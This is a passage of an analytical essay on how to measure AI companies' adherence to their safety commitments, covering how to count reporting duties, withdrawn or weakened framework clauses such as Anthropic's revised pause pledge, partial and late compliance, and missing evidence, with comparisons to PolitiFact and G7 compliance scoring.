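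Wang and colleagues count each commitment once, using each company's flagship model, and acknowledge that the commitments may also cover other models. To see how much this choice matters, suppose a company releases ten models over two years and publishes a report on nine, including its flagship. It also makes four one-off promises and keeps two.

| Way of counting the reporting duty | Reporting duty alone | With the four one-off promises |
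|---|---|---|
| Once; every release needs a report | 0 of 1 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Once; only the flagship matters | 1 of 1 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Once per release | 9 of 10 (90%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Once; credit equals the share of releases with a report | 0.9 of 1 (90%) | 2.9 of 5 (58%) |

Under the first method, one missing report out of ten counts the same as ten missing reports. Under the second, nine missing reports would not count as long as the flagship had a report. Counting once per release gives more information about reporting, but this one duty then outweighs the four other promises. The last method avoids all of these problems but doesn't give a simple yes or no.

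Counting per release also gives more weight to companies that release more models. If a second company releases one model with no report, the two companies together have published nine reports for 11 models, or 82%, but the average of their individual rates is 45%. The 82% figure is better for estimating how often a new model comes with a report, while the 45% average is better for comparing how reliable the companies are.

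The scorer also needs to decide what a release is. Anthropic's November 2024 page says in one place that the company publishes a model card or an addendum "with each new model release", and later that it only publishes a card with each new model family. The July 2026 version also refers to families. If a family of three models has one card, the scorer could count one duty kept out of one, or one out of three, depending on whether the card covers all three models.

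Some standing duties can't be counted by release. A company that promises to limit access to its model weights has to do so every day, so the natural unit is a period, such as a year. A company that already limits access can keep this promise by changing nothing, much like a party that promises to leave a policy as it is. Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties at least partially fulfilled 671 of 755 such pledges, or 89%. They left these pledges out of their statistical models because they considered them different in kind from promises of change. Excluding these pledges lowers the overall rate for governing parties from 59% to 56%.

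## How should a rewritten or withdrawn commitment be counted?

Suppose a company makes ten promises. It keeps six, breaks one and deletes the other three from its policy before they fall due. If we exclude the deleted promises, the company has kept six of seven, or 86%. If we count them as not kept, it has kept six of ten, or 60%. If the company also adds three easy promises in the same revision and keeps them, it has kept nine of the ten promises that have come due under its current policy, or 90%.

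A scorer could judge a company against the text in force when it acted. This is fair to a company that openly changes a policy for good reasons, but it also gives a perfect score to a company that deletes every promise it is about to break.

Scoring against the original text removes that loophole. A deleted promise isn't automatically broken under this rule, because the company may do what it promised anyway. If it does so for two of the three deleted promises, its rate is eight of ten, or 80%. But promises go out of date, and this rule would count a company as breaking its original promise if it replaced a poor safety test with a better one.

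The scorer could also report withdrawal as a third outcome. The company in the example would then have kept 60% of its commitments, broken 10% and withdrawn 30%. Readers can work out both the 86% and the 60% from these figures, although they don't give a single rate.

### Climate targets that disappeared

Real companies have produced almost exactly this split. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 firms with targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The targets of the other 320 (31%) had "disappeared", meaning that the firm hadn't disclosed the outcome by 2021.

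Among the 721 firms that reported an outcome, 88% met their targets, but only 61% of all 1,041 firms are known to have met theirs. Some of the 320 silent firms still disclosed their emissions, so the researchers could check their progress. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) puts their number at 117, and 63% of those would have missed their targets. If the same were true of all 320, about 72% of the 1,041 firms would have met their original targets. This is a rough estimate, because the 117 all had targets for an absolute cut in emissions and other kinds of target may have fared differently. But it suggests that leaving out the disappeared targets overstates the success rate and that counting them all as failures understates it.

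Jiang and colleagues think that some firms whose targets disappeared had quietly removed a target they were likely to miss, while others had replaced theirs with a more ambitious one for a later year. Separating the two would be useful, since only the first looks like evasion. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of these firms stopped reporting their target in 2020.

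Disappearances can also distort comparisons between groups. About 39% of energy firms had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any sector, but only two missed their targets, so a list of failures would make the sector look reliable. Targets also disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure. The researchers suggest this may be because firms there face more pressure to meet their targets, so dropping one does them less harm than missing it. The press covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances.

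### How often do safety frameworks change?

AI developers' safety frameworks are easier to track than climate targets because anyone can compare one version with the next. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment.

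Zhu classified each commitment in the older version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to another document or to a list of recommendations, and also recorded commitments that developers had added. A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength isn't.

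Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The 230 include changes that made a commitment weaker in one respect and stronger in another, which Zhu counts as weakening. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

Developers weakened more commitments than they removed. They published some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions, and the versions those eight replaced contained 361 commitments. By Zhu's counts, developers weakened 148 of these (41%), strengthened 54 (15%), removed 31 (9%), relocated eight and left about a third materially unchanged.

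A weakened commitment is harder to score than a deleted one. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft committed to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. If Microsoft now holds one discussion a year, it meets the new commitment but breaks the original. Other revisions make a commitment harder to check. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version refers only to "historical rates", so outsiders no longer have a number to compare with.

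A scorer also has to notice that a commitment has changed, and developers' explanations often don't help much. Zhu examined the 392 material changes in the eight explained revisions and found that, for 64% of them, someone who read only the developer's explanation would not learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 34% of all 392 changes, the developer mentioned the general kind of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change. For another 30%, it didn't mention the change even in general terms. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

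The reader would miss 70% of the weakened, removed or relocated commitments but only 52% of the strengthened ones. If a general mention is enough, the figures are nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. So developers mention the areas where they have loosened commitments about as often as the areas where they have strengthened them, but they are less likely to make the loosening clear.

The next table shows which kinds of clause changed. The last column covers only the eight revisions with an explanation.

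| Subject of the clause | Material changes | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 86 | 78% |
| When to test, and what result crosses a threshold | 69 | 60% |
| Safeguards and deployment measures | 69 | 71% |
| Test methods | 65 | 72% |
| What the company does after a given result | 60 | 53% |
| Disclosure | 47 | 69% |
| Security | 34 | 55% |
| Which risks to test for | 30 | 46% |
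| Involvement of outsiders | 20 | 59% |

These counts include added and strengthened clauses, and they aren't divided by the total number of clauses of each type. Governance may come first only because frameworks contain many governance clauses, so the table can't show which type of commitment is the least stable.

The announcement figures also depend on a difficult judgement. Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the sample, and no second person coded them independently. Other Claude models largely agreed with Zhu on what had changed, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes with no mention at all fell from 53% to 30%. The broader figure fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is safer to use.

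It can be difficult even to find the version of a commitment that is in force. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but two changes to Meta's framework in March 2025 were material. One removed the words that had extended the framework to models that match the most capable ones without exceeding them. Zhu advises anyone who scores a framework to name the version they used and to score it again when the developer revises it.

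### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known withdrawal is in version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous version committed Anthropic to pausing training if a model was becoming capable enough to need stronger security that wasn't yet in place.

In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, and its working test for these is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about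 their own, it will delay until it matches their level of safety. It does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is about as far along as it is.

Anthropic's main reason for changing its commitment is that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often can't establish whether a model has passed a threshold, that the political climate has turned against regulation, and that one company may be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It could have kept its old promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Doing so would also have protected its adherence rate, which means a company can get a better rate by choosing the less candid option.

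People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, stresses in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company could always revise the policy. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

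In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how this escape clause widened. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, it covered any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding without correcting them, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't follow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he describes the company as abandoning many of its commitments and treats the change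 as a matter of trust.

The score depends on whether the old pledge ever required a pause. Anthropic says it didn't, because the company put the required safeguards in place in May 2025 and rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

| Rule | Score for the pause pledge | Effect on the adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text in force at the time | Never triggered before February 2026; gone afterwards | None |
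| Original text | Not yet due; broken if Anthropic later carries on where the old text required a pause | None so far |
| Withdrawal as a third outcome | Withdrawn before it was due, with a narrower promise in its place | Reported separately |

Only the third rule records the change now. Scoring against the original text could record it later, but that will become difficult. One of the old thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and version 3.0 no longer uses it. Anthropic also never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels. An outside scorer would have to judge whether a model had passed an abandoned threshold and whether its safeguards met an incomplete standard.

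It can also be unclear which text is the original. In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. The October 2024 version allowed it to use interim measures instead, if they gave the same level of assurance. Zhu counts this as a weakening that Anthropic didn't announce. In its summary of the revision, Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

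The labels are also debatable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge, but Zhu codes the pause clause as weakened because the promise to delay when in the lead replaced it. Zhu codes a related promise to delete a model's weights as removed because nothing replaced it.

The timing of a revision is also worth recording. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It put the safeguards for that level into effect the same month. The company said the relevant threats didn't depend much on insiders stealing the model, which may be right. Still, a promise that a company relaxes just before it is due deserves more scrutiny than one it relaxes years ahead.

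Version 3.0 changed much more than the pause pledge. Of the 69 commitments Zhu traced from the previous version, only nine survived without a material change, and Anthropic added 26 new ones. One of the new commitments, to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, is easy to check. Adherence rates from before and after February 2026 would therefore measure mostly different promises, even though the policy kept its name.

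### The other pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pause commitments. The reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost", and the index recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse theirs. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

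But the finding rests on more than the reviewers' opinions, because Zhu also found relevant changes in the other three companies' frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to that from competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy. In April 2026 Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", though it also tightened part of the same commitment. These promises are not identical to Anthropic's, and Meta's concerns release rather than training.

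The institute didn't count how many pause pledges each company had made or kept, so its finding isn't an adherence rate. If none of the old pledges came due before the companies changed them, the text-in-force rule would give zero kept out of zero due, and the four companies would have no rate for this type of commitment. Reporting withdrawals separately would show that all four had weakened or withdrawn a pledge.

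All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its severe risks below their thresholds. Revising a framework doesn't cancel that promise, but it can change what the promise requires, because each company sets its own thresholds. Before removing a withdrawn commitment from the denominator, a scorer should check whether the company made the same promise in another document.

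The companies have not replaced the old pledges with anything as demanding. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. But they would do so only if several well-resourced companies in different countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms, and none has committed to go first.

### Have the White House commitments expired?

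The White House commitments end by their own terms once regulation covers substantially the same issues. A promise that ends this way isn't withdrawn. It should leave the denominator on the date it ends, but still count for the period before then.

It is less clear whether that date has arrived. The strongest candidate in the United States is California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, as Zhu explains, to publish a justification for any material change within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires signatories to maintain a framework. The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't qualify, because it is voluntary.

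These rules overlap with the White House promises on red-teaming and public reporting, at least for severe risks, but have little to do with helping citizens understand AI or supporting research on climate change. California's duty to publish a framework binds only large frontier developers, which may exclude some of the 16 signatories, and it is debatable whether one state's law can end a promise made to the federal government. The fairest approach is to judge each company and each type of commitment separately, and to count a commitment as still in force until someone can name the rule that replaced it. Otherwise a company could stop keeping a promise and later claim that it had expired.

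None of this affects the scores from Wang and colleagues, because their evidence ends in December 2024, a year before the California law took effect. Anyone who repeats the exercise for 2026 will have to decide how to count expired commitments, though the choice may not change the overall figure much. If red-teaming and public reporting had already expired for all 16 companies, they would have scored 167 of 320 points on the remaining indicators, or 52%, instead of 53.3%.

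## How is partial or late compliance scored?

A company may keep only part of a commitment that is in force and due, or keep it late. Scorers handle partial compliance in three main ways.

They can divide the commitment into yes-or-no parts and take the share that the company met:

score = parts met ÷ all parts

Wang and colleagues give partial credit only by dividing a commitment into indicators, each scored as either met or not met. Google met two of the three red-teaming indicators, so it scored 67% for red-teaming.

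They can also sort commitments into three levels: kept, partly kept and not kept. To turn those counts into a rate, someone has to decide how much credit (c) a partly kept commitment deserves:

rate = (kept + c × partly kept) ÷ all commitments

Setting c to 0 gives the strict count and setting it to 1 gives the lenient count. Half credit lies in between.

Finally, they can grade each commitment on a longer scale, usually with weights for importance:

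rate = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

### PolitiFact's "Compromise"

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has tracked the campaign promises of the last three presidents on a three-level scale. In PolitiFact's *The Obameter*, a promise that the president fulfilled or "largely fulfilled" is a Promise Kept, and one he did not fulfil is a Promise Broken. A Compromise falls substantially short of the promise but still achieves something significant toward its goal.

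PolitiFact rates promises only on their outcomes. It rates a promise Broken even if Congress blocked it, because PolitiFact decided that nobody could reliably judge how hard a politician had tried.

The line between Kept and Compromise is less clear. In an article on Joe Biden's first year, PolitiFact wrote that a promise must be fully enacted to be rated Promise Kept, which is a stricter standard than "largely fulfilled".

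The middle category, Compromise, also covers very different shortfalls. *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?* (Jacobson and Putterman, 2025) lists many of Biden's Compromises. He promised a child care tax credit of up to $8,000 and delivered it for one year. He promised a corporate tax rate of 28% and instead got extra taxes on some of the biggest companies. He promised broadband for every American, and the networks were still under construction when he left office. His promise to rejoin the Iran nuclear deal was also rated a Compromise although the effort failed, which is hard to reconcile with PolitiFact's rule that trying isn't enough.

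Biden ended his term with 33 promises kept, 32 compromises and 34 broken. Donald Trump ended his first term with 24 kept, 23 compromises and 55 broken. PolitiFact publishes these counts without saying how much credit a compromise should get, so readers have to choose that value, c, themselves. With no credit for compromises, Biden kept 33% of his promises and Trump 24%, a gap of about 10 percentage points. With full credit, the figures are 66% and 46%, a gap of about 20 points.

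### The G7 Research Group's zero

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, does set a value for the middle category. It gives a government +1 for full compliance with a summit commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. It then converts the average into a percentage:

percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2

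A score of zero therefore converts to 50%. The latest results are in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which gives the seven countries and the European Union an average of +0.61, or 80%, on 20 commitments from the 2025 summit. Of the 160 individual scores, 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for non-compliance. The strict count, which includes only full compliance, is therefore 66%, and the lenient count, which adds partial compliance, is 94%.

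Because partial compliance earns half credit, commitments with different compliance records can get the same score. The commitment to support countries with debt problems and the commitment to build a common understanding of transnational repression both scored 56%. On debt, two members complied fully, five partly, and one not at all. On repression, four complied fully, one partly, and three not at all. Half credit also gave the promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets a score of 31%, although no member fully complied.

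The group reduces the number of middling scores by splitting compound promises before scoring them. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) gives the example of a pledge to cut dependence on imported energy through conservation and the development of alternative sources. This counts as two commitments, so a government that only promotes conservation keeps one of the two. If the pledge had said "or", it would be a single commitment, and conservation alone would fulfill it.

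Governments score especially well on AI by this method. According to the G7 Research Group, compliance with the AI commitments it has assessed since 2018 averages 92%, against 78% for all subjects since the summits began. Comparing that 92% with the AI companies' 53.3% doesn't show that governments are more reliable, because the methods differ. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the group selects which commitments to assess (20 of 148 for the 2025 summit), accepts media reports as evidence and gives credit for work in progress.

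### Longer scales

A three-level scale gives the same score to a company that has barely started and one that has almost finished. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies' policies by the risk management organisation SaferAI, uses seven levels instead: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The steps are smaller at the two ends because the reviewers thought that separating a topic a company never mentions from one it mentions in passing required more precision than distinctions in the middle.

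Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, because its framework describes a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% because they only mention a related role. With yes-or-no scoring, all four companies could pass or all four could fail, depending on where the scorer drew the line.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades what companies' safety policies contain, not whether the companies follow them. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic's group scores were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to 34%, the highest of any company. The 34% is not an adherence rate, since a company with that score could have kept every promise it made.

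A scale like this could also measure conduct, but more levels mean more borderline cases. The reviewers concede that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always clear. If two scorers disagreed about which applied, one would give twice the score of the other.

### The White House commitments under three rules

The published scores for the White House commitments allow a direct comparison of strict and lenient counts. They cover 16 companies and eight commitments, which makes 128 company-commitment pairs. The company met every indicator in 24 pairs, some in 74, and none in 30. The next table shows these counts beside the results from PolitiFact and the G7.

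| | Kept | Partly kept | Not kept | No credit for partly kept | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's promises | 33 | 32 | 34 | 33% | 49% | 66% |
| Trump's promises, first term | 24 | 23 | 55 | 24% | 35% | 46% |
| G7 commitments, 2025 summit | 106 | 45 | 9 | 66% | 80% | 94% |
| White House AI commitments | 24 | 74 | 30 | 19% | 48% | 77% |

More than half of the White House cells are in the middle category, a much larger share than in any other row, so the choice of rule matters most here. Someone could use the same scores to report that AI companies kept either 19% or 77% of their commitments.

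The 53% average over indicators lies between these extremes. Weighting every commitment equally gives an average of 49%, close to the 48% under half credit.

The breakdown by type shows where the rule makes the most difference.

| Commitment type | All parts met | Average over indicators | Any part met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 1 of 16 (6%) | 64% | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Societal risk research | 1 of 16 (6%) | 55% | 16 of 16 (100%) |
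| Information sharing | 2 of 16 (13%) | 53% | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 16 (0%) | 35% | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Red-teaming | 2 of 16 (13%) | 35% | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Third-party reporting | 3 of 16 (19%) | 34% | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Model weight security | 1 of 16 (6%) | 23% | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Watermarking and provenance | 14 of 16 (88%) | 92% | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| All types | 24 of 128 (19%) | 53% | 98 of 128 (77%) |

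When partial compliance counts as well as full compliance, the number of companies credited with public reporting rises from one to all 16, as it does for societal risk research. For information sharing, the number rises from two to 16, but every company got a point for joining a forum. Without that point, only ten would have met any part of the commitment.

The watermarking count hardly changes between strict and lenient scoring, mainly because half of the companies received full marks by default. Without those eight default scores and Palantir's default score for model weight security, the strict count across all types falls to 15 of 119 (13%) and the lenient count to 89 of 119 (75%).

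The number of parts in a commitment also affects the strict and lenient counts, even if companies behave no differently. If a company has a 50% chance of meeting each part, independently of the others, it has a 25% chance of meeting both parts of a two-part commitment and a 75% chance of meeting at least one. For a seven-part commitment, the chances of meeting all parts and at least one part are below 1% and above 99%, respectively. This helps explain why public reporting, with seven indicators, has fewer full scores than third-party reporting, with two. The strict count is a poor way to compare types unless the scorer has split them into about the same number of parts.

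The lenient count is arguably right for third-party reporting, because the two alternatives in that promise would count as one commitment under the G7 coding manual. It would be much too generous for model weight security, because a company that restricts who can open its weights but stores them on a poorly defended server hasn't protected them.

Changing the scoring rule also changes which company comes first. OpenAI has the highest average, but Anthropic leads on the strict count, with five of the eight commitments fully met to OpenAI's four. On the lenient count, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all score eight out of eight, and Anthropic scores lower because it received no credit for the commitment on society's greatest challenges. The strict count also ties Palantir with Google and Microsoft at two each, although Palantir received both of its full scores by default.

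### A promise of an amount

Partial compliance should be easier to score when a company promises a quantity. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The same people said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant an equal share every year, or very little for three years and most of it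 in the fourth.

OpenAI didn't accept that it had broken the pledge. That summer it told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated publicly that OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to that work.

The two readings differ in the amount of computing power promised as well as in who receives it. The original pledge was for 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total, and 20% of current resources would be ten times as much. But "safety efforts" is a broad category, and OpenAI could count work it would have done anyway.

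OpenAI hasn't published the share that the team received. Purely for illustration, the table assumes that it was 5%.

| Scheme | Score if the team received 5% instead of 20% |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0% |
| PolitiFact | Compromise if 5% counts as something significant, otherwise Broken |
| G7 Research Group | 0, which converts to 50% |
| Share of the promised amount | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |

The last method uses the most information and seems best for this kind of promise. It works only if the scorer knows both the amount delivered and the amount promised, and here even the promised amount is in dispute. Under OpenAI's reading, the pledge isn't due until July 2027, so a scorer should leave it out of the denominator for now. Under the narrower reading, the scorer has little reason to wait, because the team no longer exists.

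### Late and missing model reports

Late reporting differs from partial compliance because the company eventually does everything it promised. Under the White House scoring, a report earned its points if it was public by 31 December 2024, even if it came out months after the model.

The G7 Research Group scores G7 commitments twice. For the 2025 summit, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen report average compliance of 75% in December 2025 and 80% the following June. Most of the changes were upward, but the United States slipped from 75% to 73%, and compliance with the commitment on peace in the Middle East fell from 94% to 81%. Scoring later gives slow governments time to catch up, but it can also lower scores.

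PolitiFact uses the end of the president's term as its deadline. Until then a promise can be rated In the Works or Stalled, but afterwards every promise is rated Kept, Compromise or Broken, as the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025) explains. Early figures are therefore hard to interpret. During Trump's second term, PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter* has shown 15 promises kept, three compromises, three broken, 22 stalled and 32 in the works. The kept promises were 71% of those with a final rating but only 20% of all 75.

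AI companies' reports have no such agreed deadline, and the White House text doesn't set one. The obvious standard is the day of release, because people start to rely on the model then. These five releases from 2025 show how differently companies have behaved.

| Model | Release | Report | Promise | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 16 April | Same day | White House public reporting | On time |
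| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | Same day | White House public reporting | On time |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March, as an experimental version | Mid-April | White House public reporting | About three weeks late |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | xAI's safety framework | About six weeks late |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | White House public reporting, if in scope | Missing |

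The public began using Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, but Google didn't publish a model card until April. Before then, it had told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. The model became generally available in June, so the card was two months early by Google's standard but late if it was due when public use began. This first card was also short, and outside experts complained that it left out important safety details, so it was arguably partial as well. In August, some 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching its Seoul commitments over the release. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

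**GPT-4.1.** OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate report. The White House text covers models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", so whether this is a good answer depends on which frontier the text means. If it means the frontier of July 2023, GPT-4.1 is in scope, because it is more capable than GPT-4. If the frontier moves as companies release better models, GPT-4.1 is probably out of scope, because OpenAI already had stronger ones. The second reading seems more natural for the word "current", but it would exempt many widely used models from reporting.

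xAI never signed the White House commitments, so the relevant promise for Grok 4 is in the company's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites Grok 4 as a failure to follow through, because xAI released it without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at the time that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI hadn't published the results.

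xAI's framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out. The final version followed in August and dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds, which the reviewers note Grok 4 had exceeded on cyber tests. Because of the six-week delay in publishing the model card, readers could no longer compare the results with thresholds that xAI still endorsed.

A scorer could give late reports full credit, no credit, or credit that shrinks with the delay. For example, if a report lost one-twelfth of full credit for each week of delay, Gemini 2.5 Pro would earn 0.75 and Grok 4 would earn 0.5.

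| Credit for a late report | All five models | Without GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Shrinks to zero over 12 weeks | 3.25 of 5 (65%) | 3.25 of 4 (81%) |
| Full | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The treatment of two late reports and one disputed model can move the result for these releases from 40% to 100%, although five hand-picked releases can't give a rate for the industry. The 12-week limit is also arbitrary, but a fixed limit would at least let readers tell a report that came a few days late from one that came after most users had moved on to the next model. Publishing the delay in days next to the score would be even more useful, because readers who prefer a different limit could apply their own.

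## If no evidence is found, was the commitment broken?

Anyone can tell that a model report is late from its publication date. But most of what the companies promised the White House happens internally, and only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires them to publish anything.

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero on a criterion when they found no document from the company that was sufficient to show it had met that criterion. A company could get a zero because it did nothing, because it did everything required but published nothing about it, or because its documents were too vague. The team acknowledges that companies may well have kept promises without leaving public evidence.

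A zero for model weight security can mean only that the team found no evidence that met the criterion. The team gave 37 zeros. Going by the written justifications, it found nothing relevant in about 23 cases, and in the other 14 or so it found related material that didn't meet the criterion. Cohere, for example, says it limits access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who need it for their role. It got no point because access to infrastructure isn't the same as access to weights, although a company that runs its models in the cloud probably keeps the weights there too. Inflection restricts access to its data and code, and got no point for the same reason. The team didn't report in any of the 37 justifications that a company had left its weights unprotected.

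A scorer therefore needs three verdicts instead of two:

| Verdict | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|
| Shown kept | Evidence that the company did what it promised |
| Shown broken | Evidence that it did not |
| Unknown | Neither |

A missing document can be evidence of a breach, but only if the company had promised to publish it.

### A range instead of a single rate

Once some verdicts are unknown, the adherence rate becomes a range:

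lowest rate = shown kept ÷ all commitments that were due and applied

highest rate = (shown kept + unknown) ÷ all commitments that were due and applied

For model weight security, the companies earned eight points with evidence. Palantir's three default points should be excluded, which leaves 45 possible points and a minimum rate of 18%. If all 37 zeros are unknown, the rate could be as high as 100%. This range is too wide to show much about how well companies protect their weights, and the published average of 23% is more precise than the evidence supports.

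The next table gives the same calculation for every type, without any default points. For watermarking, this removes the eight companies that don't generate images or audio. It also removes one point that Amazon got because its flagship doesn't produce audio.

| Commitment type | Points with evidence | Range if every zero is unknown | Can outsiders see the promised act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 26 of 31 | 84–100% | Mostly |
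| Public reporting | 72 of 112 | 64–100% | Yes |
| Societal risk research | 35 of 64 | 55–100% | Partly |
| Information sharing | 34 of 64 | 53–100% | Partly |
| Red-teaming | 17 of 48 | 35–100% | Rarely |
| Society's greatest challenges | 17 of 48 | 35–100% | Mostly |
| Third-party reporting | 11 of 32 | 34–100% | Mostly |
| Model weight security | 8 of 45 | 18–100% | Rarely |
| All types | 220 of 444 | 50–100% | |

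Treating every zero as unknown is too generous to companies when the promised act is itself public. Public reporting is the clearest case, because if a careful search finds no published safety evaluation, the company has almost certainly not published one. Counting all 40 zeros for this type as failures reduces the range to a single figure, 64%. Some doubt remains, though much less than for the other types. Companies take documents down or bury them deep in their websites, and the promise lets them withhold what it would be irresponsible to disclose.

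The watermarking range is narrow because only five scores are zero, four of them Apple's. An outsider could probably settle Apple's zero for marking images by generating images with its software and inspecting the files. Wang and colleagues relied on company documents and didn't run such tests.

Bounties are nearly as visible, since outsiders can't respond to an offer they have never heard of. But some are by invitation only. Anthropic and Inflection earned points for closed programmes, while Cohere got none because it had published too little about how its programme worked. If both open and closed programmes count, eight companies have kept the promise. We don't know whether Cohere and Salesforce have, and silence from the other six is fairly good evidence that they haven't. That puts the share of companies that kept the promise between 50% and 63%, a range narrow enough to be useful.

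Companies also tend to advertise their work on climate change or education, and Wang and colleagues doubt that companies have equally good reasons to keep it secret. Many of the zeros for this type come from programmes that the team found but judged too commercial, too narrow or too brief, so a different criterion might change those scores but more evidence wouldn't.

**Red-teaming** is much harder to see from outside. Nine companies got no point for internal red-teaming, but six of them (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Salesforce and Stability AI) had described some kind of testing. Most of the six got no point because they hadn't shown that the testing covered misuse, societal risks and national security. So more than the published 44% of companies probably did the promised internal testing, but outsiders can't tell how many more.

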